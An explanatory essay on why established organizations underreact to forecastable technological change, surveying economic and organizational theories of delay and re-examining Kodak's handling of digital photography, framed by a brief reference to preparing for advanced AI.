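# Why organizations underreact to forecastable technological change, and what that means for AI preparedness

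## What counts as a forecastable change and as underreaction

Organizations often do too little, or start too late, when a new technology threatens the way they work, even when informed people described the change years ahead. Much of the research began with firms that led one generation of a technology and disappeared in the next. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have since added theories and experiments, and the subject now covers governments, insurers and hospitals as well as firms. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones expected to follow, has made the subject topical again, because there are many public forecasts and preparedness (plans, powers, staff, money and tested procedures in place before a shock) takes years to build. The famous cases tend to combine several different failures, so the terms need defining first.

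### Discontinuities and incumbents

Most technical change is gradual. Kilns get a little larger or engines a little more efficient, and firms with older equipment keep up by improving it. A *technological discontinuity* is an advance in cost or performance so significant that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". This standard definition comes from the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986, quoted in Rothaermel and Hill, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, 2005). The advance may be in the product or in the process for making it.

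Tushman and Anderson then classify discontinuities by their effect on existing skills. A *competence-enhancing* change builds on what firms in the industry already know, while a *competence-destroying* change requires new skills and makes the old ones obsolete. Electronic calculators, for example, made the engineering skills of electromechanical calculator makers obsolete. Those firms' service and sales operations also lost their value, because the new machines needed no servicing and any office-equipment retailer could stock them.

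*Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* tested this distinction on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. It predicted that competence-destroying changes would bring in newcomers and competence-enhancing ones would entrench the leaders, and the data supported this, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. The evidence is limited, though, because the study covered only three industries and the airlines had no competence-destroying change.

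An *incumbent* is an organization established in the old technology or the old way of working. The word usually means a firm, but a tax office with paper files is an incumbent too.

A competence-destroying change does not always ruin incumbents. Rothaermel and Hill followed four industries over 26 years, each of them through one such change, and found that the effect depended on the other things a firm needs to sell a technology, such as a sales force, a reputation or a service network. Where newcomers could buy these on the open market, incumbents as a group declined. Where they were specialized and slow to build, incumbents as a group did better after the change than before it. For example, EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the business to GE Medical Systems, which hospitals already trusted for quality and service. An incumbent with assets like GE's can therefore sensibly let another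 firm do the inventing and enter later, even though this looks like complacency from outside.

The usual picture of one technology overtaking another is a pair of S-shaped curves, which plot each technology's performance against the engineering effort put into it. Performance improves slowly while engineers work out what is possible, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy improvements run out. The successor's curve starts lower, so at first the new technology is worse than the old one. An incumbent that compares only current performance concludes from good data that it has nothing to fear, when it should compare the slopes. However, S-curves are much easier to draw in hindsight, because nobody partway up one knows how high the ceiling is, and many promising technologies flatten out early.

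### Forecastable, to what degree

A change is *forecastable* if informed people could state its direction and rough timing from evidence available at the time, even if they were uncertain, disagreed with each other, or got the year wrong.

Forecastability is well tested for one kind of change, falling cost. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses historical data on 53 technologies, whose costs tended to fall exponentially at different rates. It models cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random disturbance that partly carries over into the following year. Because the disturbances accumulate, the range of likely costs widens the further ahead one looks, by an amount the forecaster can calculate in advance. The same method gives the probability that one technology will outperform another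 by a given date. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts of this kind for solar panels.

A simple trend is enough. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, which sounds closer to a real cause. Yet in the tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's, so a forecaster with only past prices and their dates does nearly as well as one who also has production data. The two laws' errors were mostly in the same direction. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), also ranked Wright's law first and found that errors grew steadily with the forecasting horizon.

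This kind of forecasting works only where there is a price series. Even then, a cost forecast is not enough to predict the consequences. For example, knowing roughly what a solar panel will cost in ten years does not settle when a particular utility will lose its customers. The direction of a change is usually easier to forecast than its timing, but an organization needs the timing to decide when to start.

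### Three different failures

People who say that an organization "missed" a technology may mean any of three things.

- **It did not foresee the change.** American commanders did not expect the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, because the signals that pointed to it sat among many others that pointed elsewhere.
- **It foresaw the change and did not act.** Kodak, which had a working digital camera in 1975 and filed for bankruptcy in 2012, is the stock example, though its record is more tangled than the story.
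- **It acted and failed anyway.** Established makers of the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon invested heavily in new technology and got less out of it than newcomers did, as AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation* summarizes the economist Rebecca Henderson's findings.

All three can end in bankruptcy, so a firm's fate is poor evidence of what went wrong inside it. The remedies also differ. Better forecasting doesn't help a firm whose forecasts were fine, and urging a firm to move faster doesn't help if it moved early but lacked the skills.

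Other writers divide the problem similarly. The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, as summarized by West in *Best In Brief*, ask leaders to recognize a threat, give it priority and then mobilize against it. Failing at either of the last two steps counts as foreseeing without acting. Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defines government underreaction as a "systematically slow and/or insufficient response" to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all. Maor distinguishes policymakers who underestimate a risk from those who estimate it accurately and still respond too weakly.

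*Underreaction* here means doing less, or acting later, than was justified by what was known at the time. An organization clearly underreacts if it foresees a serious change and does nothing, provided that acting was worthwhile. Failing to foresee a change counts only if the organization could have forecast it but did not look. Acting and failing does not count, unless the action was too small or too late from the start.

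### The trouble with looking back

"Known at the time" is the hard part of the definition, because everyone who studies a past case knows how it ended. Once people learn an outcome, they believe it was more predictable than it was, a distortion psychologists call *hindsight bias*.

The classic demonstration of hindsight bias is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students read a short passage about an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the "true" outcome, which was different for each group and so false for three of them. All the students were then asked to estimate how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage alone. Those who had read only the passage gave the British a 34% chance of victory and the Gurkhas 21%. Students told that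 the British had won put the British chance at 57%, and students told that the Gurkhas had won put the Gurkhas' chance at 38%. In all 24 such comparisons, groups told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than groups told nothing, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Students' beliefs about the ending also changed which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. The same thing happens in corporate post-mortems. The memo that predicted the new technology becomes the key document, and memos in the same archive that predicted something else are left out.

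In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, but this reduced the inflation only to 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who had not seen an ending, and they still added 8.7 points. The third result is the relevant one for judging managers and ministers, because it concerns what we suppose other people could have seen. Fischhoff concludes that when events catch a decision maker unprepared, "his misfortune appears to have been incompetence, folly, or worse" to an observer with hindsight.

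FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the exact design and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). The failures date from 2024 and 2025. Because researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, from medical diagnosis to labor disputes, the failures give more reason to doubt the size of the effect in these vignettes than to doubt that hindsight bias exists.

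When reading case histories, it therefore helps to rely on what people wrote down before the event and to check what else they were predicting in the same year. It also helps to remember that people rarely write case histories of technologies that fizzled, so the record is missing most of the warnings that managers were right to ignore.

### How long is it sensible to wait?

Waiting can be the right choice, so calling it underreaction requires some estimate of the harm it did and the benefit it could have brought.

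Suppose that preparing for a shock costs 10 and takes four years, and that an organization caught unprepared loses 200. The shock has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, if it has not come already. If the organization starts preparing today, it is exposed for years one to four and safe from year five. If it starts a year from now, it is also exposed in year five. The chance that the shock first arrives in year five is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 4.07%, so a one-year delay adds about 8.1 (4.07% of 200) to the expected loss.

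Delay can save at most the 10 that preparation costs, and only if the organization learns during the year that it need not prepare. If we ignore interest and the small chance that the shock strikes in the first year and makes the spending pointless, waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of learning this is above about 81%. Very few organizations that say they are waiting for more clarity expect that much within twelve months.

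If the yearly chance is 1% instead of 5%, a year's delay costs about 1.9, and a 19% chance of good news is enough to justify it. If the yearly chance stays at 5% but the potential loss exceeds about 246, no news the organization could hope for would justify the delay.

Economists call the benefit on the other side of this sum the *option value of waiting*. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) is the standard book on it, and Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example. A factory costs $800, which the firm cannot recover, and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will go to either $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average after the cost of the factory, so the textbook rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 on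 average. The extra $86 is the value of being able to decide against building. The effect can be large, and McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that on reasonable assumptions a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

This is the best general defense of organizations that seem slow, and anyone who accuses them of underreacting has to answer it. But Pindyck himself notes that the option to wait is worth less when there is less time to delay and when delay costs more. If the factory in his example cost under $642, the lost year of revenue would outweigh the flexibility, and the firm should build immediately.

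Another limit of the example is that it assumes the factory goes up instantly, so the firm can use next year's news as soon as it arrives. Most preparation has a *lead time*, the time an organization needs to get ready once it has decided to. Suppose a reliable alarm sounds one year before the shock. An organization that can prepare in a year should wait for the alarm, and it will never waste its 10. If an organization needs four years, the alarm comes three years too late, so it has to act on the odds as they look four years out, when they are still vague.

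Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modeled a firm resembling an electric utility, which must build capacity ahead of uncertain demand. With a one-year construction time, they found the familiar result that more uncertainty makes the firm postpone building. With eight years, uncertainty hardly affected the timing, and for plausible figures it made the firm start slightly earlier. A utility that waits until demand is high will be short of power for the eight years it spends building. In a related model, in *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, a longer lag also widens the range over which more uncertainty encourages investment.

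In the original example, an organization that starts today still has an 18.5% chance of being hit before it is ready, for an expected loss of about 37. Halving the yearly chance of the shock, from 5% to 2.5%, cuts that loss to about 19. Halving the lead time instead, from four years to two, cuts it to 19.5. The two changes help almost equally, but lead time is usually the one an organization can do something about.

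The figures are invented, and real disputes are mostly about the inputs. But the calculation shows that anyone defending a delay has to claim that useful news was likely and would come early enough to use. It also explains how a one-year delay becomes a ten-year one. If a year passes with neither shock nor news, the organization faces the same calculation as before and will wait again for the same reasons. Events may not correct this. At 5% a year, there is a 60% chance of no shock for a decade, and during that time the organization that prepared looks wasteful beside the one that did not.

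## Theories of why established organizations wait

Economists explain waiting by what an incumbent would gain or lose by acting, and on their account a firm that waits may not be making a mistake. Organization theorists explain it by what happens to a warning inside the organization, and most of their theories describe firms that would have done better to act.

### Old profits as a reason to wait

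Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year from an old technology and would earn 12 with a new one. If an outsider introduces the new technology first, the incumbent earns 3 and the outsider earns 5.

An incumbent that nobody can challenge, perhaps because it holds an exclusive license, can have less reason to adopt a new technology than an outsider would. For example, adoption might raise the incumbent's annual profit from 10 to 12, a gain of 2, while an outsider allowed to enter would gain 5 because it has no old profit to give up. If adoption costs the equivalent of 4 a year, the outsider would adopt and the incumbent would not.

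An incumbent gains less from a new technology than a newcomer does because the new profits replace old ones. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, and business writers usually call it cannibalization. The argument goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared a monopolist with an inventor licensing a cheaper production process to a competitive industry.

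Suppose a product costs 60 to make, and customers buy 40 units at a price of 60 and one fewer for each increase of 1 in the price. A monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. If a new process cuts the cost to 40, the monopolist charges 70, sells 30 units and earns 900, so the process is worth 500 to it. In a competitive industry, the price is already 60 and customers buy 40 units, so the inventor can charge producers a royalty of 20 per unit and earn 800.

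Arrow proved that the gap grows with the size of the improvement until it equals the monopolist's entire old profit. If the cost falls to 10, the process is worth 1,625 to the monopolist and 2,025 to the inventor, a difference equal to the old profit of 400. But the gap shrinks relative to the monopolist's gain. The inventor's gain was 60% larger than the monopolist's for the modest improvement and is only 25% larger for the big one. The replacement effect therefore does little to explain why an incumbent would ignore a technology that could multiply its profits.

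Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its own market, and he treated a monopolist exposed to newcomers as closer to the competitive case. His proof covers cheaper ways of making the same product. New products are harder to analyze because an incumbent may be able to sell them alongside the old ones. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this literature, concludes that a newcomer has the stronger incentive if the new product makes the old one obsolete. If the new product merely suits different tastes, a monopolist can have more to gain than a newcomer, according to earlier work summarized in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023). A technological discontinuity, by definition, leaves the old technology unable to compete, so Arrow's ranking should hold for it.

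If the replacement effect explains the delay, an incumbent should wait longer the more the new product would take from its own sales, and should move promptly in a market where it has no existing sales to protect. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how much of the delay in disk drives came from cannibalization.

### Moving first to keep a rival out

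Now suppose the outsider will certainly adopt if the incumbent does not. The incumbent gets 12 if it adopts and 3 if it doesn't, so adopting is worth 9 to it. Because that is more than both the cost of 4 and the 5 the outsider could gain, the incumbent moves first. Investing early to keep a rival from entering is called *preemption*. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out the theory in 1982.

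The incumbent's 9 exceeds the outsider's 5 because a monopolist with the new technology earns 12, while two competing firms earn only 8 between them, and the other 4 goes to customers through competition. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, shows more generally that the incumbent will outbid the outsider whenever monopoly profit exceeds the two firms' combined profits after entry.

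Gilbert and Newbery treated the race as an auction for a patent. The outsider will never spend more than 5, so the incumbent wins by spending slightly more than that, and keeps just under 7. This is less than the 10 it earned before the threat, but much more than the 3 it would earn if the outsider won.

Gilbert, who helped develop the theory, lists the strong assumptions this result needs. The firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win, the patent must close off every other way into the market, and the incumbent must start as a monopolist. Vickers shows that preemption can fail if there is more than one way in. If either of two patents would let the outsider enter, the incumbent has to spend 5 on each, or 10 in total, to protect something worth 9, so it gives up. Where several incumbents share a market, each would like another to pay for blocking the newcomer, and possibly none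 does.

Salant (1982) raised a different objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If firms can sell patents to each other, an outsider that is better at research will win the patent race and then make a deal with the incumbent. Vickers thinks this rarely helps the outsider in practice, because competition authorities would probably block a sale that preserved a monopoly.

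A firm may also preempt rivals without adopting the technology itself. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) point out that in Gilbert and Newbery's model, a monopolist may patent a new technology and then neither use nor license it. To outsiders, the unused technology looks like neglect, even when the firm spent a good deal to patent it. There is some evidence that preemptive patenting is profitable. Ceccagnoli finds that it improves the returns to research for incumbents that have market power or face a threat of entry.

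A researcher could test for preemption by checking whether firms that had been slow suddenly invest or patent when a particular rival comes close to entering.

### When nobody knows who will succeed

Entry is seldom certain. Suppose the incumbent thinks an outsider will enter with probability *p*. Adopting is worth 2 if the outsider stays away and 9 if it would have entered, so its average value is 2 + 7*p*. At a cost of 4, adopting is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 29%. A board that believes entry is 20% likely is therefore right, given that belief, to wait. If the evidence available at the time pointed to 60%, the board failed to foresee the threat, and urging it to be bolder would not have corrected its estimate.

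Uncertainty about when an innovation will succeed can make the incumbent lag even when it sees the threat accurately. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the biggest spender always wins. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) assumes instead that spending only raises the chance of success in any given period. It considers an innovation so superior that whoever gets it takes the whole market. In the running example, the winner would then earn 12 and the loser nothing. Adopting is worth 2 + 10*p* to the incumbent and 12 to the outsider, so unless entry is certain (*p* = 1), the incumbent has less to gain and spends less.

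That arithmetic uses a single period, but the model depends heavily on timing. Vickers explains the intuition. The incumbent collects its old profit until someone succeeds. If it eases off a little, it lowers its own chance of winning but expects to collect that profit for longer. The outsider has no such profit to prolong. If the incumbent knew when the outsider would succeed, it could collect until just before then and step in. When the date is random, it can't time its move this way, and any effort it makes risks ending the old profit early.

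In Reinganum's model, the incumbent has less than an even chance of winning the race against one challenger. Vickers notes that against several equally placed challengers, it is less likely to win than any one of them. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* extends the model to a series of innovations, in which each leader soon loses its place to a more inventive challenger.

This reversal is not general either. Gilbert reports that when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. The order of moves also matters. Gilbert and Newbery replied to Reinganum with an example in which research involved no uncertainty and the challenger was still more likely to win. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds that an incumbent able to commit its research budget first invests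 more than any outsider if anyone may join the race.

Economic theory therefore predicts that incumbents will delay when the new technology would wipe out the old, the date of success is uncertain, and they cannot commit themselves in advance. A firm might also wait for better information because waiting has option value, but that motive would slow an outsider in much the same way. An explanation of why incumbents in particular are late must rest on something that outsiders lack.

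### Routines that make an organization reliable

In a real organization, one person reads the warning, another controls the money and a third would have to do the work. The economic models leave out this division because they treat a firm as a single decision maker with all the relevant information.

*Organizational inertia* is the tendency of routines, structures and beliefs to persist when circumstances change. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that it results from how organizations achieve the reliability and accountability that customers, investors and regulators favor. A health care provider, for instance, has to be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment (Kelly and Amburgey 1991). To perform consistently, an organization has to reproduce its structure every day, which it does by standardizing its routines and treating its goals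 as settled. Both practices make its members resist change.

Responding to a warning about a new technology often means changing what Hannan and Freeman considered an organization's core: its goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. Changing any of these temporarily sacrifices the reliability that kept the organization in business. One change also tends to force others in connected departments, so the disruption lasts longer than the people who approved it expected. Managers who sense this can respond to the warning with a pilot project or a committee instead, which leaves the core unchanged.

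Hannan writes on his own page that because core features are so hard to change, populations of organizations change mostly through selection, as old organizations close and new ones open.

If the theory is right, older organizations should change their cores less often than younger ones. Those that try should also fail more often for some time afterward, even if they chose the right direction. The replacement effect predicts neither pattern, because Arrow's calculation includes neither a firm's age nor any penalty for switching beyond the cost itself. The inertia theory is less definite about size, whose effect is hard to determine.

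### Knowledge built into the design of a product

Some incumbents respond poorly to changes that look minor. In the mid-1950s, RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio using technologies the company was already good at, but RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with such radios, and for many years it made them with technology licensed from RCA. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, yet it took almost eight years to respond to rivals' small copiers in the 1970s and lost half its market share in the process.

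Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain such cases by distinguishing *component knowledge*, or knowledge of a product's parts, from *architectural knowledge*, or knowledge of how the parts fit and work together. An *architectural innovation* changes how the parts are linked but not the basic idea behind each part.

Their example is a maker of large ceiling fans. For this company, a better blade is a small improvement, and central air conditioning is a radical change that requires new technical disciplines. A portable fan has the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan, but its motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the weight of its housing affects how well the blade works. The company already knows the parts but has to relearn how they interact.

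This is hard because of how the maker came to organize its work. In the early years of an industry, engineers try many arrangements, as when carmakers experimented with steam, electric and gasoline engines. Once most producers settle on one arrangement, engineers stop reconsidering it for each new model and concentrate on improving the parts. Knowledge of how the parts fit together becomes part of the firm's communication channels, information filters and habits of problem solving. The motor group, for example, learns which colleagues it needs to consult and which it can ignore.

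When the portable fan appears, the motor and blade groups each examine their own part and correctly report that it contains nothing new. No group is responsible for noticing that the links between the parts have changed, so the firm can wrongly conclude that the fan is nothing new even though every department's report is accurate.

Henderson and Clark's theory predicts that incumbents will sometimes handle a small change worse than a large one. They say that a radical innovation poses "unmistakable challenges" to an established firm. In Reinganum's model, by contrast, incumbents are most certain to lag when the innovation is large enough to take the whole market. The theories also differ on spending. Under the replacement effect an incumbent invests little, while a firm with the wrong architectural knowledge may invest a great deal and still get a poor product. The title of Henderson's study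 of the makers of circuit-printing machines includes both possibilities, as underinvestment and incompetence, and AcaWiki describes the study as an attempt to deal with two competing theories of why established firms fail.

### Budgets that follow current customers

A firm can also have the money, skills and a working prototype and still never fund the product. *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) models how this happens, based on a study of the disk drive industry.

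Before managers back a project, they ask whether customers want it, how big the market will be and whether it will make money. Bower and Christensen (1995) remark that the better managers are at asking these questions, the more closely the firm's investments match its customers' needs. Managers can answer all three questions for a project that an important customer has requested. Such a project attracts ambitious staff, and senior managers defend it when money is tight. Managers have no good answers for a technology that has no buyers yet, and it languishes "for lack of impetus and resources", possibly without a formal decision against it.

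The damage comes later because technology can improve faster than customers' needs grow. A technology that is at first good enough only for a new market keeps improving until it also satisfies the old one, and the firms that grew up with it then enter the old market.

The same firms that failed this way had no trouble with harder technologies that their customers wanted, which helps distinguish the theory from its rivals. If customers determine how an incumbent spends its budget, it should miss even simple technologies that its current customers reject and quickly adopt those that a large customer requests. The theory also differs from the replacement effect early in a technology's life. The first buyers in a new market are not the incumbent's customers, so selling to them barely reduces its existing sales, and cannibalization gives it little reason to stay out.

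Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, raises questions about the theory's use for prediction and its explanation of incumbents that succeed. The prediction problem is serious because, if analysts recognize a technology as disruptive only after it has brought down an established firm, the theory will fit every failure without helping anyone foresee one. Testing the theory requires recording what current customers think of a technology before its outcome is known.

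### Limited attention

A simpler possibility is that the people with the power to act were focused on other issues. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that what a firm does depends on which issues and answers its decision makers focus on. Their focus depends on their situation and on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships steer issues into particular meetings and procedures.

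Suppose a research department sends a good memo about a new technology to the head of research, whose committee cannot allocate money. The committee that controls the budget meets once a month, and its agenda includes the quarterly results, a strike and a product recall, all of which have deadlines. The memo has no deadline, so it waits for a quieter month, even though nobody disputes its contents.

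Organizations exist partly to cope with people's limited attention. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, traces the idea that hierarchies and job descriptions direct attention because no one can attend to everything. Directing attention toward some things directs it away from others, and the results differ between firms. Cai and Canales (2023) cite General Electric as a company that brought attention together around new ideas, and Nokia as one that struggled to do so and neglected emerging issues.

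The weakness of this theory is circularity. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) defines strategy as the pattern of an organization's attention. On that definition, saying that a firm failed because it paid too little attention comes close to saying that it failed because it did too little. A test of the theory has to measure attention separately from action, for example by counting how often a subject comes up in minutes or letters to shareholders and then seeing what the firm does next. The theory can also be tested by experiment, since it implies that moving an issue from one agenda to another should change the response even if incentives, skills and information stay the same.

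### Rigidity under threat

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and organizations under threat and proposed that all three tend to become more rigid. The theories so far suggest that a strong enough warning would help, but this proposal gives a reason to doubt it.

"Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior" (Staw, Sandelands, and Dutton, 1981) argues that a threat has two effects on an organization. People consult fewer sources and rely more on what they already believe, and control tightens as a few senior people make more of the decisions and review budgets more strictly. Both effects push the organization toward whatever it already does best. This helps when the threat is familiar, such as an ordinary recession, because the practiced response is probably the right one, but it leads the organization to do more of the wrong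 thing when the threat is a technological discontinuity.

This theory and the theory of preemption make opposite predictions about how an incumbent responds as a rival comes closer. Under preemption, the incumbent invests in the new technology. Under this theory, it cuts experiments and puts more effort into the old product. Both responses can occur in one firm. In a study of newspapers, Clark Gilbert (not the economist Richard Gilbert) found that a sense of threat led firms to fund new ventures but also made the routines governing those ventures more rigid.

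The theories are distinct on paper but much harder to tell apart in a single case. RCA's portable radio could illustrate most of them. RCA already sold radios, so a portable might have taken some of its own sales. The portable linked familiar parts in a new way, and it was apparently inferior to what RCA's customers were buying. RCA's engineers may also have had little access to the people who set the budget. All of these could be true at once, and the outcome alone does not show which mattered most.

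### Which mechanisms could work without profits or rivals

Most of this theory is about firms, but ministries and public hospitals can ignore warnings too. Whether each explanation also applies to them depends on its assumptions.

The economic mechanisms depend on an organization having profits to protect, and public bodies have none. Arrow argued that the best allocation of resources to invention would require funding from government or some other body not governed by profit and loss. But he did not assume that such bodies would choose well, and cited the economist C. J. Hitch's view that government funding is biased against risky inventions and too centralized.

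The organizational mechanisms mostly require only departments, routines and busy people, so they may also apply outside firms, though extending them takes some judgment. Henderson and Clark wrote about manufactured products, so applying their theory to a service in which departments pass cases to one another is an inference. Christensen and Bower drew on theories of how organizations depend on whoever supplies their resources, which for a ministry would be a legislature or a finance department.

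Preemption is the only one of these mechanisms that makes an incumbent move sooner, and it works only if the incumbent has both profits to protect and a rival. Hannan and Freeman relied on competition as a correction, because a firm that keeps its old routines may lose its market to a new one. Public bodies such as tax offices tend to lack that correction. A ministry can therefore have most of the causes of delay without either of these limits on it. An insurer is closer to the firms in the theories, and a hospital's position depends on how it earns its money and whether patients can go elsewhere.

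| Mechanism | Needs a profit stream? | Needs a rival? | Ministry | Insurer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect | Yes | No | Not literally, though a unit may protect its budget or staff in a similar way | Yes, if a new kind of policy would displace a profitable one | Yes, if it earns fees from procedures that the new technology would replace |
| Preemption | Yes | Yes | Rarely, unless another agency could take over the task | Yes | Only where hospitals compete for patients |
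| Easing off to prolong current profits | Yes | Not for the motive itself, though Reinganum's result compares an incumbent with a challenger | No | Yes | Sometimes, if it depends on fees |
| Reliable routines | No | No | Yes, since it must account for its decisions to legislators and auditors | Yes, since regulators and policyholders expect consistency | Yes, since it must show that staff follow accepted treatment |
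| Knowledge of how the parts fit together | No | No | Probably, where several departments share one service | Probably, where separate teams price, sell and settle policies | Probably, where a patient passes between specialties |
| Budgets steered by customers | No, but someone must supply the money | No | Yes, with legislators in the place of customers | Yes | Yes, with health insurers or public funders in the place of customers |
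| Limited attention | No | No | Yes, because crises and elections fill the agenda | Yes, because renewals and claims do | Yes, because today's patients do |
| Rigidity under threat | No | No, any serious threat is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

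## Case histories from photography and telephony

Many of the best-known stories about organizations that ignored a new technology come from photography and telephony. Researchers who later re-examined some of these cases using archives and interviews often describe a different failure from the one in the well-known story.

### What Kodak foresaw

Kodak made its money from film. Its founder, George Eastman, sold cameras cheaply because every buyer would need film, and he estimated that each camera would lead to sales of at least twenty rolls. In the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment*, the management scholar Kamal Munir puts Kodak's peak share of the US film market at almost 70% and its gross margin on film at close to 70%.

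In the established narrative, as *Missed Moments* (Moon, 2019) describes it, these profits made Kodak's senior managers complacent. They relied on film's margins and lacked the foresight to prepare for digital photography, even though Kodak had invented the digital camera. Other writers call this denial.

Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, checked this story by interviewing 27 people who had made decisions at Kodak, with an average of 24 years there, and by reading the company's annual reports, regulatory filings, executives' speeches and staff newspaper. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, retell the story with more about Kodak's businesses outside photography.

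In 1975, Kodak engineer Steve Sasson finished a prototype of the first portable digital camera. It captured 10,000 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of about 10 million. After several presentations to senior managers, Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. The managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and thought the images were too coarse and the camera too expensive. The decision was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975.

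They also worried about film. When Sasson's supervisor asked the head of the division whether the work should continue, the division head replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Vinokurova and Kapoor, who report the exchange in another draft of the 2022 paper, point out that the work did continue.

By 1978, Kodak's forecasters expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002, so the forecasters had the direction and rough timing right 24 years ahead.

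Sony demonstrated a prototype electronic camera in August 1981. Around that time, one of Kodak's largest retail customers asked Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether it should be concerned. With the chief executive's support, Barabba studied the core technologies and likely adoption rates of film and digital photography. According to Global News Siliguri's *How Kodak Failed* (2018), a repost of an article by the business writer Chunka Mui, the study found that digital photography could replace film and that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare.

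The study is evidence of foresight, although Mui tells this story to show how long Kodak stayed in denial. The study's main error was to expect the change too soon. Worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999, eighteen years after the study.

Picture resolution was fairly easy to forecast. Sasson's camera had 10,000 pixels in 1975, and a Kodak sensor had 1.4 million by 1986, growth of about 57% a year. At that rate sensors would have matched film around 1990. But customers also needed an affordable camera, decent batteries, a computer that could store the files and some way to print them. In the mid-1990s a digital camera as sharp as film still cost thousands of dollars. Some models needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures, and an inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print a single photograph. Kodak did not control most of these technologies, and when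 digital replaced film depended on the slowest of them.

### Kodak's attempts to adapt

Kodak spent heavily on the technology that its forecasters expected to replace film. From the early 1980s it put a third of its research budget into digital technology. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986 and sold the first digital single-lens reflex camera in 1991, for $20,000 or more. In 1994 it made one of the first consumer digital cameras, which Apple sold under its own name as the QuickTake. Vinokurova and Kapoor report in their published history that 80,000 QuickTakes sold in the first year, but in their working paper they give sales of 40,000 and say that Apple was disappointed.

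Kodak also tried to depend less on film. In 1975 it launched an office copier so good that David Kearns, later Xerox's chief executive, compared its effect on Xerox to an atomic bomb. By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the market for high-volume copiers. Xerox then reorganized its product development, and by 1984 Kodak's share had fallen below 20%. In 1988 Kodak bought a pharmaceutical company, Sterling Drug, for $5.1 billion, hoping to find medicines among the 500,000 compounds it had accumulated through film research. By 1991 its health division was earning about a quarter of the company's profit, but payments on the debt from the purchase left too little for drug research.

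George Fisher, who came from Motorola to become Kodak's chief executive in 1993, decided to concentrate on photography. Kodak spun off its chemical business that year, sold Sterling in parts for a total of about $6.2 billion in 1994, and sold its copier sales and service business in 1996. Fisher expected the digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year.

"We thought that digital would come fast," Fisher said, and when it did not, Kodak needed an interim strategy. As part of it, Kodak and four Japanese companies developed a new film format for cameras with some digital features. The partners expected to sell 8 million of these cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that many. Fisher and his finance chief also looked for a buyer for Kodak. They held talks with Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, and at one point considered buying Apple.

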